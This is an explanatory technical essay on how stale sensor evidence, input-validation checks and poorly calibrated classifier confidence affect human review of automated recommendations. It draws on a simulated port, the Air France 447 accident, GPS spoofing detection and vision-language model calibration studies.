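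The result may show that a person has too little time to do the job. Under an American nuclear standard summarised by GlobalSpec, response times determine whether an operator may perform a safety action or it must be automatic. The same test would be useful for decision support. If checking a recommendation takes 30 seconds and the crew have 16, an "approve" button does not add a safeguard. The designer has to find more time, provide a quicker check or admit that the system is in effect automatic.

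### How old the evidence is

Review time is the time left before the deadline, which is different from decision age, the time since the measurements were taken. In *Decision Age*, Monzon Baeza (2026) worked out how this age depends on the number of sensors that have to agree.

If a sensor measures every P seconds and its data take d seconds to reach the computer, each reading is already d seconds old when it arrives. It is d + P seconds old by the time the next reading replaces it. At a random moment, the age of the latest available reading is equally likely to be anywhere between those limits, so the average age is d + P/2 seconds.

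Now suppose that there are n such sensors and that the software raises an alarm only when k of them support it. The evidence is as old as the k-th freshest report, because the rule is not satisfied until that report is included. If the sensors have the same P and d but take their measurements at unrelated moments, the mean age is

d + P × k/(n + 1)

The fraction comes from geometry. If n points fall at random on a line segment, they cut it into n + 1 pieces of equal average length, so the k-th point lies on average k/(n + 1) of the way along.

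With d = 1 second, P = 6 seconds and n = 3, the mean age is 2.5 seconds if any one sensor is enough, 4.0 seconds if two must agree and 5.5 seconds if all three must. The object in the worked case travels 700 metres in 2.5 seconds and about 1.5 km in 5.5 seconds.

The same formula gives the average time from an object's appearance to its k-th report, if each sensor notices the object at its first look. Waiting for reports from three sensors instead of one therefore uses about three more of the crew's 16 seconds. The evidence gets older still during the review, unless the display keeps updating.

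### The port simulation

Real sensors report at different rates. Monzon Baeza simulated a port with six sensors watching for a boat approaching at about 30 knots. A boat at that speed covers 100 metres, the assumed reaction distance, in 6.49 seconds, so Monzon Baeza treats evidence older than that as out of date.

The mean age of the evidence was 0.75 seconds when any one sensor could raise the alarm and 7.1 seconds when all six had to agree. The evidence was never too old when up to four sensors had to agree, but it was too old in 14% of decisions with five and 62% with six. Only the rule changed, not the sensors or data links.

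The paper then describes removing one sensor at a time while still requiring five to agree. It gives figures for losing the daylight camera and for losing AIS, the system ships use to broadcast their identity and position. The other rows below come from applying the paper's formula to its sensor settings.

| Sensor lost | Its reporting interval | Mean decision age | Decisions based on evidence that is too old |
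|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.2 s | 14% |
| AIS | 10.0 s | 5.2 s | 31% |
| Drone camera | 8.3 s | 6.2 s | 45% |
| Radar | 3.7 s | 7.1 s | 62% |
| Underwater microphones | 2.3 s | 7.1 s | 62% |
| Infrared camera | 1.7 s | 7.1 s | 62% |
| Daylight camera | 1.5 s | 7.1 s | 62% |

Losing a fast sensor does more harm than losing a slow one. The rule requires five reports, so when all six sensors are working, the software can ignore the oldest report, which is usually from AIS or the drone. When only five sensors are working, it needs every report. If AIS fails, the software still has to wait for the drone, but if the daylight camera fails, it has to wait for both AIS and the drone. Removing either fixed camera to save money would cause the same delay, even though the two cameras together set the age of only 2.1% of decisions in normal operation.

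An enemy could exploit this by blinding one camera, which would make most of the port's decisions too old even though every remaining reading was accurate. If the rule required all six sensors, blinding one would stop the alarm from ever sounding. The degraded mode should therefore specify how k changes when n falls. Requiring four of the five remaining sensors would mean one fewer sensor confirmed each alarm, but by the paper's formula it would bring the share of decisions that are too old back to 14% after the loss of a fast sensor, and to zero after the loss of AIS or the drone.

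The mean age can hide a large increase in decisions that are too old. When the link to the drone, the slowest and governing sensor, worked only 70% of the time, the mean age rose only from 4.2 to 4.8 seconds, but the share of decisions that were too old rose from 14% to 24%. The simulation supports Monzon Baeza's recommendation to write the requirement as a limit on that share.

None of the figures come from a working port, and four of the six reporting intervals are the author's design choices. The formulas also assume that delays are constant and that the sensors' timings are independent. The second assumption fails if the sensors share a congested link. The simulation matched the formulas almost perfectly over about 1.2 million decisions, but it shared most of their assumptions, so the match confirms the algebra without showing how a real port would behave.

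Measuring decision age in the field also requires reliable clocks. Each reading needs a timestamp from the moment of measurement, and the paper warns that clock drift can corrupt the result undetected when satellite navigation is unavailable. Spoofed GPS time could do the same by making old readings look recent.

The age of evidence is also only a rough guide to its error. Tracking software can project a boat's position forward from its last known course, so a six-second-old position may be nearly right unless the boat has turned. A ship's registered name rarely changes, even over six months. A single age limit would therefore be too strict for some kinds of evidence and too lax for others.

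### What agreement costs

Requiring several sensors to agree protects against one that is wrong, but the evidence gets older and the crew have less time to review it. In the three-sensor example, each extra sensor that must agree shortens the review time by 1.5 seconds. Requiring two of the three to agree is often a sensible compromise, since a single bad sensor can't raise the alarm or block it.

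The mean age of the evidence is 4.0 seconds when two of three sensors must agree, the same as for one sensor working alone. A designer can therefore add two sensors to the first and gain protection without making the evidence older on average, although the extra sensors cost money. *Decision Age* states in its abstract that adding sensors makes automatic decisions older, but this is true only if the rule also requires the new sensors to agree. With five sensors and a rule that still requires only two to agree, the mean age falls to 3.0 seconds. However, two bad sensors could then raise a false alarm, and there are more likely to be two bad sensors among five than among three.

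Earthquake warning involves the same conflict, on a scale of seconds. ShakeAlert, the system for the US West Coast, runs two detection algorithms. The usually faster one can work with one second of data from one station and half a second from three more, according to *Implementation of a Machine Learning Classifier*. The other needs at least four neighbouring stations to record ground acceleration above about 0.2% of gravity, according to ShakeAlert.

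On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned the public of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) explains that five stations had supplied misleading data. Three were wrong because of a single communications fault, one had a broken seismometer, and one picked up local noise.

A rule requiring six stations would have stopped that alert, but it would also have delayed warnings of real earthquakes. Counting the three stations behind the faulty link as one would have left three independent reports, fewer than either algorithm's minimum of four. This remedy can also delay warnings if the next independent station is further away. The fastest seismic waves travel at roughly six kilometres a second, so waiting for them to reach a station 30 km further away adds about five seconds. USGS is working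 on changes to prevent false alerts while keeping detection extremely fast, but did not say how much delay it would accept.

### Ways to buy time

Detecting the danger earlier is the most direct way to gain review time. Seeing the object at 25 km instead of 20 km would add 18 seconds and more than double the review time. But distant signals are weaker and predictions over longer periods are less certain, so false alarms increase. EUROCONTROL allows air traffic services to cap the warning time to keep unnecessary alerts at a tolerable level. A crew checking a false alarm may miss the start of a real danger.

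Faster software can also leave more time for review, but Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, doubt that it would in nuclear early warning. A missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and some strategists hope that AI would identify an attack sooner and give leaders longer to think. They argue that an AI system with an excellent test record can still be wrong about a particular launch, in ways that a person would not expect and may struggle to understand. Checking the system's answer could use up all the time it saved.

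The warning is sound, though the paper gives no timings. Leaders would also have to verify an alert from an older system, so only the extra checking that AI requires should be subtracted from the time it saves. If the software saves three minutes and adds one minute of checking, leaders still gain two minutes. A buyer should ask how much time the software saves and how much checking it adds.

**Taking reversible steps first** allows preparation and review to happen at the same time. In the worked case, suppose that turning the ship and readying a launcher take eight of the 20 seconds needed to respond. If the crew do both while still identifying the object, review time rises from 16 to 24 seconds. They can stand down if the object turns out to be an airliner. A train that slows after a false earthquake warning can likewise speed up again, with a delay of a few minutes.

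Reversible steps have drawbacks too. Aiming a weapons radar at an unknown aircraft may look like the start of an attack and provoke one. Frequent preparation tires the crew and may make them readier to fire, because people tend to stay close to their starting point. Amoroso and colleagues suggest that this effect, called anchoring, can draw reviewers towards a system's advice. Some steps are also reversible only for a while. Pausing an insulin pump for a few minutes while its user does a finger-prick test does little harm, but pausing it for many hours can be dangerous.

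**Delaying the irreversible step** means waiting until the last moment when it would still work. The faster the defence acts, the later that moment is. While the CBS crew were in the Red Sea, another American destroyer used its last-resort gun to shoot down a cruise missile about a mile away. At 280 metres a second, a missile covers that mile in under six seconds, so a crew that chooses to wait for the gun gives up almost any chance of a second attempt.

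Waiting does much less harm when the organisation has set the deadline itself. Amoroso and colleagues cite anonymous Israeli sources who told +972 Magazine that they felt judged on how many targets they produced and had no time to examine each one deeply. When the target is a building, a commander can allow another hour for a new photograph without changing the software. This slows the campaign, and the commander sometimes loses the chance to strike because the people or weapons inside have moved.

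A long delay also makes an approval unsafe. Monzon Baeza suggests that permission to use force could lapse once the evidence behind it reaches a certain age, and leaves policymakers to set the limit. Such a rule could have forced a fresh look at the Minab school before the strike, if the system counted age from the last photograph that someone had compared with the file.

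## Checking inputs before a recommendation is made

Software can run six checks on a reading before using it in a recommendation. An age limit requires the fewest resources. The table lists all six roughly in order of the resources they require.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Old or out-of-order readings | A fresh reading that is wrong; a faulty clock | Microseconds |
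| Physical range | Impossible values | Wrong values that are possible | Microseconds |
| Rate of change | Sudden jumps | Slow drift; a wrong value that has settled | One reporting interval |
| Comparison between sensors | One sensor that differs from the rest | Several sensors wrong together | As long as the slowest sensor it needs |
| Comparison with a prediction | Readings that don't fit recent behaviour or physics | Slow drift; any error that fits the model | One interval for a jump, many for a drift |
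| Signal authentication | Forged messages | Genuine signals that someone rebroadcasts late; faults in the sensor itself | About half a minute for Galileo satellites |

### Age, range and rate of change

A timestamp check discards any reading whose timestamp is too old. It fails when a sensor sticks and the data link puts a new timestamp on the old value. Software can look for this by counting identical readings, because a working sensor with some noise rarely gives exactly the same number many times in a row.

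The check itself can also stop working. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) ordered airlines to switch the Boeing 787's electrical power off and on at intervals, because the aircraft could lose its monitoring for stale data after 51 days of continuous power, and people on board might not notice. A maintenance test that sends the system an old message would show whether the check still works.

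The right range limits depend on the situation. An airspeed of 97 knots is ordinary on a runway but impossible for an airliner in level cruise at 35,000 feet. A single range wide enough for the whole flight would accept 97 knots in cruise, whereas limits that change with altitude would reject it, but only if the altitude reading is correct. No range check would have caught the false glucose reading of 60 in the earlier example, because some patients really do have a glucose level of 60.

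A rate check catches values that are possible in themselves but changed too quickly from the previous reading. If an aircraft's reported position jumps 200 km in ten seconds, the implied speed is 20 km a second, about 80 times an airliner's. EASA uses this method to look for spoofing in aircraft broadcasts. But the jump happens only once, and by the next report the false position is steady and passes the check. The software therefore has to store the alarm and treat the sensor as suspect until independent evidence clears it.

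### Comparing sensors with one another

Suppose three speed sensors read 250, 249 and 140 knots. The average is 213, which is far from all three. The median, or middle value, is 249, so the bad sensor has almost no effect however wrong it is. If two sensors fail in the same way and the readings are 250, 141 and 140, the median is 141, which comes from one of the faulty sensors.

Automatic rejection can make this worse. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, describes how the Airbus A330 handles airspeed readings. The flight control computers normally use the median of three speeds. If one differs too much from the other two, they drop it and use the average of the remaining pair. If the readings were 250, 141 and 140, and only 250 was correct, a rule like this would drop the 250 and continue with 140.5. If the remaining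 two then move too far apart, the computers reject both, because the difference between them doesn't show which one is wrong.

Voting depends on sensors failing independently. Suppose each of three sensors has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 in a million. If a shared cause, such as ice, also disables two or more sensors on 1 flight in 10,000, or 100 in a million, it accounts for almost all the risk, and a fourth sensor of the same type would hardly reduce that risk.

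Sensors can agree on a wrong reading, as has happened on Airbus aircraft with the vanes that measure angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the angle is too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. According to AIN's *EASA Issues AD for A320/330/340 Flight Manuals* (2014), regulators acted after a harmless incident on an A321. Blocked vanes could trigger the stall protection, which would push the nose down continuously, and in the worst case pilots could not stop it even by pulling the stick fully back. Under the interim procedure, crews were to leave one air data computer on and switch off the other two. This kept the protection from acting on the false agreement, though a risk of false stall warnings remained.

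The shared cause can arise during manufacturing. EASA described an earlier case in which incorrect cleaning had left machining oil inside the vane sensors. The oil thickened in the cold and slowed the vanes, and could have affected two or three of them similarly. Test flights of two new aircraft revealed the fault.

It is best to compare instruments that work on different principles and have as little as possible in common, including suppliers, wiring and software. But each extra sensor that has to agree makes the evidence older by the time it is used, as the port simulation showed.

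### Comparing a reading with a prediction

A model can supply an expected value without another sensor. Tracking software, for example, projects an aircraft's next position from its last position and speed. When the new reading z arrives, the software calculates a score:

score = ((z − p)/s)²

Here p is the predicted value and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the reading and the prediction, a measure of how far apart they usually are when everything works. With a prediction of 100, a standard deviation of 4 and a reading of 115, the score is (15/4)², or about 14.1. If the errors follow a bell curve, the scores follow a chi-square distribution, and only 0.1% of good readings score above 10.8. The software uses 10.8 as its cutoff, so it rejects the 115 but would accept anything between about 87 and 113.

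A slow drift passes this test at every step, because each accepted reading shifts the next prediction. Suppose the true value stays at 100 while the sensor drifts upwards by 1 with each reading, and the software moves its estimate halfway towards every reading it accepts. Ignoring noise, the gap between reading and prediction settles at 2 and the score at (2/4)², or 0.25. After 60 readings the estimate is nearly 60 too high, but the drift alone has not brought the score near the limit.

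Averaging the gaps helps because random errors tend to cancel, while a drift always pushes the same way. In this example, the average gap would cross the same 0.1% limit after about 45 readings. At one reading a second, that is nearly three times the 16 seconds of review time in the ship example, and by then the estimate would be more than 40 too high.

A better remedy is to check the suspect sensor against a prediction it cannot influence. BEA gives the example of an A330 cruising into a 30-knot headwind when ice blocks a speed probe. The measured airspeed drops from 461 to 182 knots. The ground speed comes from inertial sensors and does not change, so the computer attributes the difference to the wind and calculates a tailwind of 249 knots. Wind cannot change by 279 knots in an instant, so a check on the calculated wind would expose the fault even if all the probes had iced up and agreed.

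An abnormal difference between ground speed and airspeed doesn't show which value is wrong. EASA lists it as a symptom of GPS spoofing, in which case the ground speed is false. Software that assumed the airspeed probe was at fault would reject the good instrument. It needs a third source to decide between them.

### Errors that fit the model

Prediction tests and voting both use residuals, the differences between the readings and the values that best explain them. Both therefore miss the same kind of error, which *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) described for electricity networks.

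A grid control centre collects more meter readings than it needs. Software finds the state of the grid that best fits them all, adds up the squared residuals and raises an alarm if the total is above a chi-square limit. The method assumes that bad readings leave large residuals, but Liu and colleagues showed that carefully chosen false readings can change the estimate without raising an alarm. Engineers call this false data injection.

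The laws of physics allow only certain combinations of readings, and the residual measures how far the actual readings are from the nearest allowed combination. An error that turns one allowed combination into another changes neither the residual nor the score. Similarly, comparing the clocks in a house can't reveal the error if they are all ten minutes slow. Lowering the limit on the score would therefore only reject more good data.

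An attack on a grid would be hard to carry out. According to Liu and colleagues, the attacker would need to know the grid's current layout, which changes often and is normally available only in control centres. The attacker would also have to alter readings from meters that are often physically protected. Experienced operators might still notice something odd. The analysis uses a simplified, linear model of the grid, which becomes inaccurate for large networks.

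Errors can also pass this check without an attacker. If three speed probes ice up equally, their readings still form an allowed combination, matching those of a slower aircraft. Only information from outside the set, such as the ground speed in BEA's example, can reveal the error.

### Air France 447

On Air France flight 447, the input checks detected the fault within seconds, but the aircraft still crashed. On 1 June 2009, the A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic with 228 people on board. BEA concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked its Pitot probes, the tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. It had three probes feeding three separate speed calculations, but all three probes were exposed to the same cloud. Such blockages usually clear within a minute or two.

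Two of the speeds fell within about a second and a half. The flight control computers have a check for this that trips when the voted speed drops by more than 30 knots in one second. The autopilot disconnected, and the controls switched to a mode without stall protection. The flight director disappeared about three seconds later.

The flight director is a decision support system that uses a pair of bars on each pilot's main screen to show which way to steer. The pilot may follow them or not. The computers that drive it compare three speeds with one another. If they classify fewer than two as valid, they remove the bars but leave the function switched on. The bars return automatically once two speeds have agreed for about one second, but the autopilot and automatic thrust stay off until a pilot presses a button.

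During the rest of the flight the bars came back six times. Times in the table run from the moment the autopilot disconnected.

| Bars visible | Duration | Vertical target |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 16 s | 4 s | Cruise altitude |
| 21 to 31 s | 10 s | Climb at 6,000 feet a minute |
| 37 to 38 s | 1 s | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute |
| 42 to 95 s | 53 s | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute |
| 167 to 173 s | 6 s | Climb at 1,400 feet a minute |
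| 232 to 233 s | 1 s | Not recorded |

Before the fault, the bars had shown the crew how to hold their altitude. From the second return, they showed how to keep climbing, and only a short label on the screen indicated the change. The main stall warning began at 46 seconds, four seconds after the fourth return. At that moment the bars indicated that the nose should be slightly higher, but the crew needed to lower it. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea 263 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected, killing everyone on board.

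The BEA thought it likely that the pilot flying had tried to follow the bars, but could not be certain. The bars were one factor among many. The pilot's own inputs had started the climb, and a simulation indicated that without any inputs the altitude would have changed little. The crew had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, and they never began the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which crews in similar incidents also rarely used.

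The bars could return because of two separate weaknesses. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2015-0124R3* (2017) confirms the first, which is that the bars could reappear when two speeds became similar while both were still wrong. The crew could then re-engage the autopilot, which might make an abrupt pitch command. BEA could only partly reconstruct the speeds at the time of the first three returns on flight 447, so wrong speeds may well have agreed then.

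The other weakness is that a recommendation based on correct inputs can still be unsafe if its goal has become outdated. By the fourth and longest return, two of the three speeds were correct again. The input check correctly passed them, but the advice was still dangerous because its target was a climb that the aircraft should not have been making.

BEA recommended that EASA review the logic for showing the bars again, especially when a pilot should have to switch them back on. Requiring the pilot to do so would be consistent with how the autopilot works and would prompt the crew to check which targets the bars were using. BEA also recommended a review to ensure that the bars either disappear or give suitable orders during a stall warning. It also asked EASA to study a dedicated message for the speed fault. Several computers had detected the problem with the speeds, but the screen showed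 only its consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot.

In December 2010, EASA told crews not to reconnect the autopilot until the airspeed readings had been consistent for 30 seconds. Later software prevents the autopilot from engaging when airspeed is unreliable, and newer versions also check whether several angle-of-attack vanes have stuck at the same time.

A 30-second rule for the flight director would have prevented five of the six returns and delayed the longest one until about 71 seconds, well after the stall warning began. This assumes that the crew would otherwise have flown the same way, which nobody can know. The rule would also delay the return of good advice. That seems acceptable for steering bars in cruise, since pilots can fly without them, but 30 seconds would be far too long for a ship's crew with 16 seconds to decide.

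### Checking satellite signals

The integrity check in a GPS receiver, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, is another residual test. A receiver must solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs at least four satellites. A fifth provides a spare measurement, which is enough to detect an inconsistency, but identifying the faulty satellite takes a sixth.

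The chi-square limit depends on the number of spare measurements. A receiver using eight satellites has four to spare, so its 0.1% limit is 18.5, compared with 10.8 for one spare measurement. International standards allow up to ten seconds between a fault and an alert during a basic satellite-guided aircraft approach.

Spoofed signals pass this test for the same reason as the false meter readings in the power grid. To detect them, a receiver has to check for features of real signals that the false ones lack. Real signals come from satellites spread across the sky, so an antenna with several elements can distinguish them from false signals that all arrive from the direction of one transmitter. A sudden rise in signal strength can also indicate spoofing, though strength varies for ordinary reasons too, such as the aircraft banking. The receiver can also compare its position with one calculated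 from inertial sensors, as long as those sensors have not already been corrected with false GPS data.

Comparing aircraft can also help. EASA counts jamming only when several aircraft in the same area report poor accuracy and each had broadcast a good signal for long enough earlier in the flight, so that one faulty receiver is not mistaken for an attack. The check identifies jamming by finding receivers that fail together, a pattern that would hide the fault in a voting scheme.

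Authentication checks where a message came from rather than whether it is plausible. The European Union's Galileo satellites have offered authentication to all users since 2025. Each satellite sends a short code with its data and releases the key for checking that code about 30 seconds later. A forger cannot calculate the right code before the key is public. Authentication could stop a receiver from storing the forged orbit data that delays terrain warnings.

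Galileo's signal authentication has limits. An attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them late with their codes intact, so the receiver needs a trustworthy clock to notice the delay. Authentication does not protect against jamming. Most airliners rely on GPS alone for satellite navigation, and its civilian signals carry no authentication codes.

### New detectors and their test results

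The European Commission's *AIRING*, a study of the protection aviation will need by 2030, distinguishes between detecting interference, navigating despite it and locating its source. Recent projects differ in which of these they attempt.

The European Space Agency (ESA) supports a jamming and spoofing detector for the Airbus A320. ESA's *Jamming/Spoofing Event Recognition System (JASPER)* describes a nine-month first phase that began in September 2025. The German manufacturer f.u.n.k.e. AVIONICS leads the work, and the German Aerospace Center supplies a prototype receiver that it had already tested in flight. Spider's Web's *Piloci dostaną ostrzeżenie o fałszywym GPS. Europa rozwija kluczowy system* (2026) reports that the partners presented the first phase's results on 22 October 2026. Warnings are to appear on the electronic flight bag, the device pilots use to read charts and documents.

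JASPER would give crews an alert that identifies jamming or spoofing, which current cockpits lack. It would not replace the aircraft's own receivers, so a false position could still reach the terrain computer and set off a "Pull up!" warning. The first phase was meant to define the product and its route to certification. ESA gives no detection rate.

In 2025, the technology company GMV tested a ground monitoring system at Jammertest, an event in Norway where the organisers broadcast real jamming and spoofing on a fixed schedule. Inside GNSS's *New GMV Monitoring System Detects and Localizes GNSS Spoofing and Jamming* reports that the system detected jamming and spoofing reliably in laboratory and outdoor trials. It located the sources with errors ranging from less than one kilometre to several kilometres, depending on geometry and conditions. That is accurate enough to warn an airport or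 direct a search, but the system does not correct cockpit data.

Airbus sent a test aircraft to the same event and used an antenna that can indicate the frequency and direction of jamming. Airbus's slides listed the antenna results as still awaiting analysis. ESA's *No signal left behind* describes a project at an earlier stage, in which the company onocoy simulated and collected spoofed signals to train AI to tell them from real ones. Later phases, if they go ahead, would cover training and validating the detection software for use on onocoy's network.

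"Reliable detection" is too vague for a buyer. Suppose spoofing affects 1 flight in 100, and a detector catches every case but also raises a false alarm on 1 flight in 100. Half of its alerts would be false, and crews might soon discount them, as they now discount terrain warnings. The buyer needs to know what share of attacks the detector misses and how many false alarms it raises per flight, both measured on signals its designers had not seen.

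### What to do when a check fails

Once a reading fails a check, the software can drop the sensor, give it less weight, withhold the advice or warn the operator.

Dropping a sensor works when one of several independent sensors has failed, but it reduces redundancy and can remove the wrong one. People make the same mistake when they switch sensors manually. On flight 447, one pilot switched the other's display from the second speed source to the third just before the second recovered, so the wrong speed stayed on the screen for longer.

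Widening the uncertainty keeps the reading but reduces its influence. In the earlier example, suppose the prediction and the sensor are equally reliable. The software would normally move its estimate halfway from 100 to 115, to 107.5. If the software triples the typical error it assigns to the sensor, it moves the estimate only a tenth of the way, to 101.5. This works well for a sensor that has become noisy but poorly for a spoofed receiver, because many false positions will still pull the estimate away even if each has less weight.

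Withholding advice is reasonable when the operator can manage without it. Withholding commands is much safer than withholding warnings. A pilot can see that steering bars have disappeared and that there is no advice to follow, but may assume that a silent warning system means there is no danger. A warning system therefore has to show when it has stopped working.

A message about the fault leaves the decision with the operator, but it uses some of the review time and competes with other alerts. In the 46 seconds before the main stall warning on flight 447, another alarm sounded for 34 seconds in total, and BEA thought the crew might never have registered the stall warning.

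These responses can be combined. If checks indicate that a terrain computer's GPS data may be wrong, the computer could withhold the look-ahead warning, notify the crew, and keep the basic warning from the radio altimeter. This would prevent many false commands, but it would also suppress real warnings when the GPS data was correct.

### When the rejected data were right

Even with the 0.1% limit on false rejections, most of the readings the test rejects may be good. Suppose that 1 reading in 10,000 is bad and the test catches 90% of the bad ones. In a million readings, it rejects 90 bad ones and about 1,000 good ones, so about 8% of the rejected readings are bad. A false rejection does little harm if another reading arrives a tenth of a second later, but it can be serious if one failed test excludes the sensor for the rest of the flight.

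The false rejection rate also rises in an emergency, because the model describes only normal behaviour. If the true value jumps from 100 to 115, the test rejects about two in three good readings, compared with one in 1,000 before. If the software discards those readings and keeps predicting 100, it will reject most later good readings too.

One remedy is to keep the rejected readings and compare them with one another. If several in a row agree on a new value, the prediction may be wrong. But an iced probe or a spoofed receiver also gives steady readings, so consistency over time, like agreement between sensors, doesn't prove that the readings are correct. The software needs an independent source to determine whether the readings or the prediction is wrong. Without one, it should present both possibilities instead of silently choosing between them.

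Mistakenly rejecting an input can silence a correct warning, as happened on Air France Flight 447. The A330's computers treat the angle of attack as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, because the vanes need enough airflow to give a reliable reading. This rule is mainly meant to prevent false stall warnings. But the aircraft stalled so deeply that its measured speeds fell below 60 knots, and the warning stopped while the stall continued.

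When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. At least twice, the pilot pulled the nose back up in response, and the warning stopped. The warning restarted ten times after the first 100 seconds. The valid readings in that period never showed an angle below 35 degrees, and the warning threshold was at most about 10 degrees. BEA thought it was doubtless already too late to regain control by the time the captain returned to the cockpit, so the intermittent warning probably did not decide the outcome, though it made the situation harder to understand.

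BEA recommended a review of how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds. One possible change is to let a low speed reading prevent the warning from starting, but not stop a warning that has already begun. On the ground, low speed is a good reason to keep the warning from starting. In the air, seconds after a valid stall warning, the same reading is more likely to mean that the stall has got worse, so the warning should continue until other evidence shows that the aircraft has recovered.

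## Calculating a confidence that falls when the data are bad

Input checks miss some bad readings, including the most convincing fakes, so some recommendations will rest on wrong data. The confidence shown beside a recommendation should fall as its data become more likely to be wrong, but in many of the classifiers researchers have tested since 2019, it falls too little or hardly changes.

### What a confidence figure should mean

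A system is well calibrated if its recommendations are right as often as its confidence implies. Of the tracks it labels hostile with 80% confidence, 80% should be hostile. To test this, an engineer takes cases with known answers, groups them by the system's stated confidence and counts how many it got right in each group. The figures below are for an imaginary system.

| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Right | Actual success | Gap |
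|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 118 | 59% | 1 point |
| 80% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 5 points |
| 95% | 500 | 410 | 82% | 13 points |

This system is overconfident, and the gap is widest where its confidence is highest. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps, weighted by the number of recommendations in each row:

ECE = (200 × 1 + 300 × 5 + 500 × 13) / 1,000 = 8.2 points, or 0.082

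A low ECE doesn't make a confidence figure useful. A system that is right 75% of the time and displays "75%" for every case has an ECE of zero, but the figure doesn't help the operator tell good advice from bad. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026) reports nearly this result for a small vision-language model, a program that answers questions about pictures. The confidence that the model stated in words had an ECE of only 0.011, but when a right answer and a wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher stated confidence only 56% of the time, little better than chance. The model's internally calculated probabilities had a worse ECE, 0.053, but ranked such pairs correctly 95% of the time.

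A buyer should therefore ask for a ranking figure as well as the ECE. The Brier score reflects both calibration and ranking. In its simplest form, it is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The system that always displays 75% scores 0.19, and a perfect one scores 0.

### From accuracy to the chance that an alert is true

Suppose 2% of 10,000 radar tracks are hostile. With good data, the system flags 95% of the hostile tracks and 5% of the harmless ones. Bad sensor data change those rates to 80% and 20%.

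| | Good data | Bad data |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks flagged | 190 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Harmless tracks flagged | 490 of 9,800 | 1,960 of 9,800 |
| Flags that are right | 190 of 680, or 28% | 160 of 2,120, or 7.5% |
| Unflagged tracks that are hostile | 1 in 932 | 1 in 197 |

A display that still shows "95%" overstates the chance that a flag is right by 67 percentage points when the data are good and 87 when they are bad. The 95% is a test result, but it would equal the share of correct flags only if half of all tracks were hostile. Test sets often have that mix because engineers want plenty of examples of each kind.

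The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after the flag = odds before × (share of hostile tracks flagged / share of harmless tracks flagged)

Before the flag, the odds that a track is hostile are 1 to 49. A flag multiplies those odds by 19 when the data are good, but by only 4 when they are bad. If intelligence reports raise the estimated share of hostile tracks to 20%, the starting odds are 1 to 4, and a flag is right 83% of the time with good data and 50% with bad. The starting share matters as much as the quality of the sensors, and in a real conflict it is often a guess.

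Usually nobody is certain that the data are bad. Suppose the input checks put the chance at 30%. A flag is then right with probability

(0.7 × 190 + 0.3 × 160) / (0.7 × 680 + 0.3 × 2,120) = 16%

The flag also raises the chance that the data are bad, from 30% to 57%, because bad data produce three times as many flags. This calculation is a simple way to make confidence fall when it should, but it requires error rates for both good and bad data, and many suppliers will have measured only those for good data.

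### Why classifiers stay confident

A learned classifier calculates a score for each label in its training set, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The usual conversion, called softmax, raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Scores of 6 for airliner, 2 for fighter and 1 for helicopter give the airliner 98%.

Only the gaps between the scores affect the percentages. If fog weakens the evidence for every label equally, so that the scores drop to 3, −1 and −2, the airliner still gets 98%. The classifier also has no label for "none of these". Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained classifiers on handwritten digits and then gave them a dataset with no digits in it. Most of the methods they tested still gave high confidence.

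Training does little to correct overconfidence on degraded images if nearly all the training images are clear. According to Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, the usual reward for a correct answer penalises a confident error no more than an uncertain one. Vision-language models can also go wrong by guessing from the wording of the question. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, cite a driving test in which models often relied on general knowledge or text when the image was degraded or missing.

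### What the tests found

Later work built on a study by Ovadia and colleagues, who distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased, whichever method they used to calculate confidence. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, an ordinary network had a median ECE of 0.102 across the distortions, and an ECE of at least 0.164 on a quarter of the distorted sets.

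Commercial vision-language models later showed the same weakness. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) collected more than 3,700 answers from GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, all of which are now obsolete. In one example, GPT-4V correctly identified a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. After the researchers added some noise to the picture, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence.

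Fauzan and Surya measured the problem in metres of visibility. They added computer-generated fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five small models to identify an object from four options. Accuracy fell halfway to chance when visibility dropped to 12 to 16 metres. At just under two metres, four of the models were no more accurate than chance, but their average internal confidence was still between 68% and 84%. The fifth model had low confidence throughout. The distances are approximate because they depend on an estimate of how far away the objects in each photograph were, but the gap between accuracy and confidence does not depend on that estimate.

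They also found that the fog in a standard set of test distortions was equivalent to visibility of 55 to 110 metres and hardly affected these models. A supplier could truthfully report that a model had passed the standard fog test without having tested it in fog thick enough to make it fail.

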